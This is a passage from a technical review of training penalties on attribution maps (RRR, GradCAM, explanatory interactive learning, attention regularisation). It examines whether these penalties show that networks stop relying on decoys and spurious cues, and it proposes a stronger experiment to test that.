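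The evidence for the switch is therefore the location of the largest gradients, but the penalty itself acts on gradients. Smaller gradients in the corners show that the penalty worked as designed, but they don't show which rule the network used. The argument isn't entirely circular, because the large gradients moved to the three top-row pixels and not to any of the 18 uninformative ones. A network that still relied on the corners, but with small gradients there, would have had no obvious reason to become sensitive to those three pixels.

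On small training sets, penalizing the corners lowered accuracy and penalizing the top row improved it, so the penalty evidently affected what the network learned and not just its gradients. But these accuracies don't show which rule a particular network learned.

The experimenter could test which rule a network uses by generating images whose corners match but whose top row contains a repeated colour, and others whose corners don't match but whose top row has no repeated colour. A network that used the corners would assign the first kind to the class whose images satisfy both rules, while one that used the top row would assign it to the other class. The proportion of images assigned to each class would also show whether some networks combined the two rules, as the gradients suggested.

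Teso and Kersting did measure the switch without relying on their attribution method, LIME. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, whose inputs recorded whether each pair of pixels had the same colour. In this representation each rule corresponds to a known set of weights, $w_0^*$ for the corners and $w_1^*$ for the top row. They split the learned weights into

$$
w = \alpha_0 w_0^* + \alpha_1 w_1^* + \text{remainder},
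$$

so that $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ show how much of each rule the classifier had learned. A version that favours solutions with few nonzero weights leaned towards the top-row rule at first, then moved clearly towards the corner rule when a simulated user corrected its explanations. A version without this preference learned both rules, and the corrections had little effect. The same feedback can therefore succeed or fail depending on the model.

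### When people choose what to penalize

The corrections came from a procedure that Teso and Kersting call explanatory interactive learning. The program picks an example, predicts its label and displays an explanation. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts, and the program adds counterexamples in which those parts have changed. If the label and the explanation both look right, the program asks for no feedback. A decoy that the explanation fails to show therefore goes uncorrected, so the procedure does depend on the attribution method finding it.

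How much the result depends on the attribution method varies with the experiment. In the colour experiment, when the corner rule was the target, LIME highlighted four pixels and the user marked any that were irrelevant to that rule. Four pixels chosen at random from the 25 would include at least one of the three top-row pixels used by the other rule 42% of the time. Random highlights would therefore also have produced many useful corrections, and a run with them would have shown how much LIME contributed.

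In their experiment on decoy pictures of clothing, Teso and Kersting randomized the decoy pixels in copies of every training image, so LIME did not have to find the decoy. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, report test accuracy of 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per image, and 85% with three. RRR also reached 85%. The experiment shows that the corrections work once someone knows where the decoy is.

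Schramowski and colleagues' plant dataset is a more demanding case because nobody had added the cue deliberately. Their network detected a fungal infection in images of sugar beet leaves that record many wavelengths of light. Its balanced accuracy was 99%, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. GradCAM maps showed that the network often judged infected samples by the nutrient jelly around the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the jelly reflected light differently around healthy and infected samples, so the cue was real. A plant biologist then decided that the background was never a valid reason, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty on its GradCAM scores there.

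To test both networks, they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value. Balanced accuracies are in per cent:

| Background in the test images | Unpenalized | GradCAM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the background in training | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole image in training | 50 | 82 |

The unpenalized network's accuracy fell to chance with one of the replacement backgrounds. This intervention supports GradCAM's indication that the network relied on the background. The evidence is coarse, because the biologist only had to learn that the background mattered, and the mask then covered all of it in every image. The penalized network's accuracy also fell, by 8 and 13 points, although its maps now highlighted only leaf tissue. It may still have used the background a little, or the uniform backgrounds may have been too unfamiliar. Either way,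 someone relying on the maps alone would have overestimated how well the network would cope with the change.

Schramowski and colleagues report weaker evidence from a network trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. Some horse pictures have a text label in the lower left corner, and the map for the network trained without a penalty highlighted it. After training with a penalty, the map no longer highlighted the label, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy could have fallen because the network lost a useful cue or because the penalty harmed its performance more generally. Pasting the label onto pictures of cats and dogs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

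Interactive learning also relies on people who tend to believe the maps. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions with identical images and predictions. Without explanations, 35% thought the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the correct pixels and fell to 12% when they did not. Schramowski and colleagues found that wrong explanations similarly reduced trust among 106 participants. A map that wrongly looked sensible could therefore persuade users to stop correcting a network that still relied on a decoy. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes faithful explanations.

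### Letting LIME choose what to penalize

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, automate the choice. Their aim is to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. After an initial round of training, their program flags a feature as spurious if it meets any of these conditions:

- LIME gives it a high score, but a separately trained reference network does not support its importance.
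- Its input gradient is large.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the image changes slightly.

The program then blanks out the flagged features, penalizes their squared input gradients and trains on adversarial examples. Afterwards, it computes new LIME scores and repeats the cycle. LIME's slowness matters less here because it only runs between rounds.

Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. These improvements come from the full procedure and can't be credited to LIME, because training on adversarial examples alone makes networks more robust, and a large gradient is enough to flag a feature without LIME. The relevant comparison would replace the flagged features with the same number of random ones and keep everything else the same. The reference network may also have learned the same misleading cue,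 in which case it would support the cue's importance.

They also derive a lower bound on the input change needed to alter the network's answer, which is supposed to link explanations to robustness. The derivation requires the gradients of the flagged features to be small, but the bound omits those gradients. If a network depends only on flagged features, each with a small gradient, the bound divides by zero and implies that no change could alter the answer, although a large enough change to those features would. The derivation therefore doesn't show that suppressing the features flagged by LIME makes a network robust.

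### Checks with a second attribution

When training penalizes a method's attribution to the decoy, a low score from the same method afterwards is not independent evidence that the model relies little on the decoy. A different attribution method is a better check, and *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) shows how much the choice of method can matter.

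They trained a language model to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, using annotations of the words that justify each verdict. Their penalty is the difference between the attribution and the annotation, so it rewards high scores on relevant words as well as low scores elsewhere. They applied it to one of three attributions. Attention is the weight the model's last layer gives to each word. Attention rollout combines these weights over all the layers. Input×gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. They then examined every network with all three attributions and two more elaborate methods, ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the layers.

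The table shows how well each attribution agreed with the annotations. An agreement score is roughly the per cent chance that a relevant word ranks above an irrelevant one. The last column gives the network's F1 score, averaged over both classes, on longer film reviews that it had not trained on.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
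| Unpenalized | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Attention penalty | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Rollout penalty | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 |
| Attention penalty, forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Rollout penalty, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

With the attention penalty, the attention scores agreed much better with the annotations and F1 rose by two points, but agreement rose only slightly for ALTI and hardly changed for the other attribution methods. The gains in attention agreement and F1 therefore don't establish that the network had learned to use the relevant words. Ferreira and colleagues found that DecompX and ALTI were the most faithful of their methods on the unpenalized network, so it is hard to blame the small changes on faulty attributions.

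Their explanation is that the network could satisfy the penalty in its last layer while the lower layers worked as before. Each layer mixes information between words, so by the last layer the representation of a relevant word can also contain information from irrelevant ones. High attention to that word therefore doesn't show where the information came from. Consistent with this, agreement with the annotations improved only in the last layer.

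In the rows marked "forced low", the penalty had to stay close to the lowest value it could reach. For rollout, this changed all five attributions, probably because the network couldn't satisfy the penalty in one layer. But F1 fell below that of the unpenalized network, as it did on the other sets of reviews. The networks that seemed to rely most on the relevant words therefore did worse on unfamiliar text. Forcing the penalty low for input×gradient reduced F1 even more, to 75.8 on the longer reviews.

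The two-point improvement is small compared with the spread between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points without a penalty. It came largely from fewer runs generalizing badly. Weight decay can't explain the differences, because Ferreira and colleagues set it to zero throughout. They tested one pretrained model on one kind of task, and their measures of reliance are themselves attributions. They could confirm that the network still used the irrelevant words by replacing those words and recording how often the answer changed.

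### Better accuracy without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether networks that generalize better also have maps that match expert masks more closely. They first used a decoy dataset in which the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the class, and the two positions were swapped in the test images. Here, the networks with better maps generally had better test results.

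Two chest X-ray datasets gave a different picture. For the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one hospital collection, compared with 10% at test time. For pneumonia, the misleading cue was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. Viviano and colleagues compared RRR with several other methods:

- **GradMask** penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
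- **ActDiff** makes the network's internal features similar for an image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.
- **Masked training** uses only the shuffled copies, but the network sees ordinary images at test time.

They measured test performance with AUC, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. They measured the quality of a map by its overlap with the mask. To compute this, they selected as many of the map's top-scoring pixels as the mask contains, then divided the area shared by the selected pixels and the mask by the total area the two cover. The overlaps below are for occlusion maps.

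| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the attribution map's overlap with the mask halved. Input gradients and integrated gradients also matched the mask less well. On the heart images, masked training gave the best AUC, but its overlap was slightly smaller than the unpenalized network's. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt whether such maps can diagnose a network that has learned the wrong features.

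This result shows how well the maps agree with a mask, which is not the same as faithfulness. The direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the area that experts marked. A network could use this cue inside the mask, or stop using it without relying more on the marked area, and in some of these cases a faithful map would overlap poorly with the mask. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a misleading cue within the mask. The contrast with the crosses suggests that decoy datasets are unusually favourable to attribution maps, because the decoy occupies its own part of the image.

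RRR's results are weak evidence against gradients as an attribution method, because the penalty may have been almost inactive. In both X-ray experiments, the hyperparameter search selected the smallest penalty coefficient in its range, 0.0001. The search used validation images in which the misleading correlation was reversed, as in the test images. When Viviano and colleagues repeated the pneumonia experiment with validation images like those in training, and with every coefficient set to 1, no method reached an AUC above 0.43.

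### A stronger experiment

A better experiment would measure reliance directly, compare it with the attribution scores before applying any penalty, and check whether the more faithful attributions also work better in the penalty. Researchers could do this with existing methods and small networks.

They would first train an unpenalized network and take held-out images that it has not seen. For each image they would repaint the decoy in each of the nine other training shades, leave everything else alone, and record how far the predicted probabilities move. If $\hat y_k(x_i^{s})$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$ with shade $s$, and $s_i$ is the original shade, the reliance on the decoy in that image is

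$$
r_i = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{s \ne s_i}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|\hat y_k(x_i^{s}) - \hat y_k(x_i^{s_i})\big| .
$$

The value of $r_i$ is 0 if the shade makes no difference and 1 if every change of shade moves all the probability to other classes. Because all the shades occur in training, changing the shade avoids the unfamiliar inputs that blanking out the square would create. A faithful attribution should give the square higher scores in images with a higher $r_i$. Rank correlations would allow comparison of attributions with different scales.

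The researchers would then train networks with each attribution as the penalty, varying the penalty's strength, and measure $r_i$ again. They should also report accuracy on images without a decoy, since a network that gives the same answer for every image doesn't rely on the decoy either. The decoys should include a small square, a large panel, a colour that covers the object and a planted word. For the colour and the word, the swap would use the other values seen in training.

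The controls need some care. Shuffling the scores within the square leaves the RRR penalty unchanged, so it would test nothing. If the program instead shuffles the scores $a_d$ over the whole image in every training step, the expected penalty is

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_d m_d\,a_{\pi(d)}^2\Big] = \frac{16}{784}\sum_d a_d^2 ,
$$

where $\pi$ is the random shuffle. A new random mask of sixteen pixels in every step has exactly the same expected penalty. Both controls amount to a weak penalty on all the gradients, so they test whether general smoothing is enough to remove the decoy.

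Researchers should test whether removing the decoy requires faithful scores by keeping the correct mask and breaking the attribution. For example, they could compute the input gradients after replacing the last layer's weights with fixed random numbers. The scores would no longer describe the network's predictions, but the penalty would still weaken the connections from the square to the earlier layers. If this version removed the decoy as effectively as the intact one, then removing the decoy would not be evidence that the intact scores were faithful.

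The experiment should try as many weight decay strengths for the unpenalized network as values of $\lambda$ for the penalized networks. It should also compare each penalized network with an unpenalized one whose gradients outside the square are about equally small. Otherwise a smoother network could be mistaken for one with a better attribution.

Testing the intact penalty and two broken versions with four attributions, four decoys, five strengths and ten random starts would take 2,400 training runs, and testing weight decay alone would take another 200. RRR took roughly eight minutes per run in the *Typology* comparison, and at that rate all the runs would take about 15 days on one machine.

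The most informative decoys would be the ones on which the attributions disagree before training. One candidate is the two-valued decoy where the model's output changes sharply between the two values, a change that plain gradients miss. Integrated gradients from one value to the other would measure it correctly. If a penalty works because its attribution method is faithful, the integrated-gradient penalty should remove this decoy and RRR should fail.
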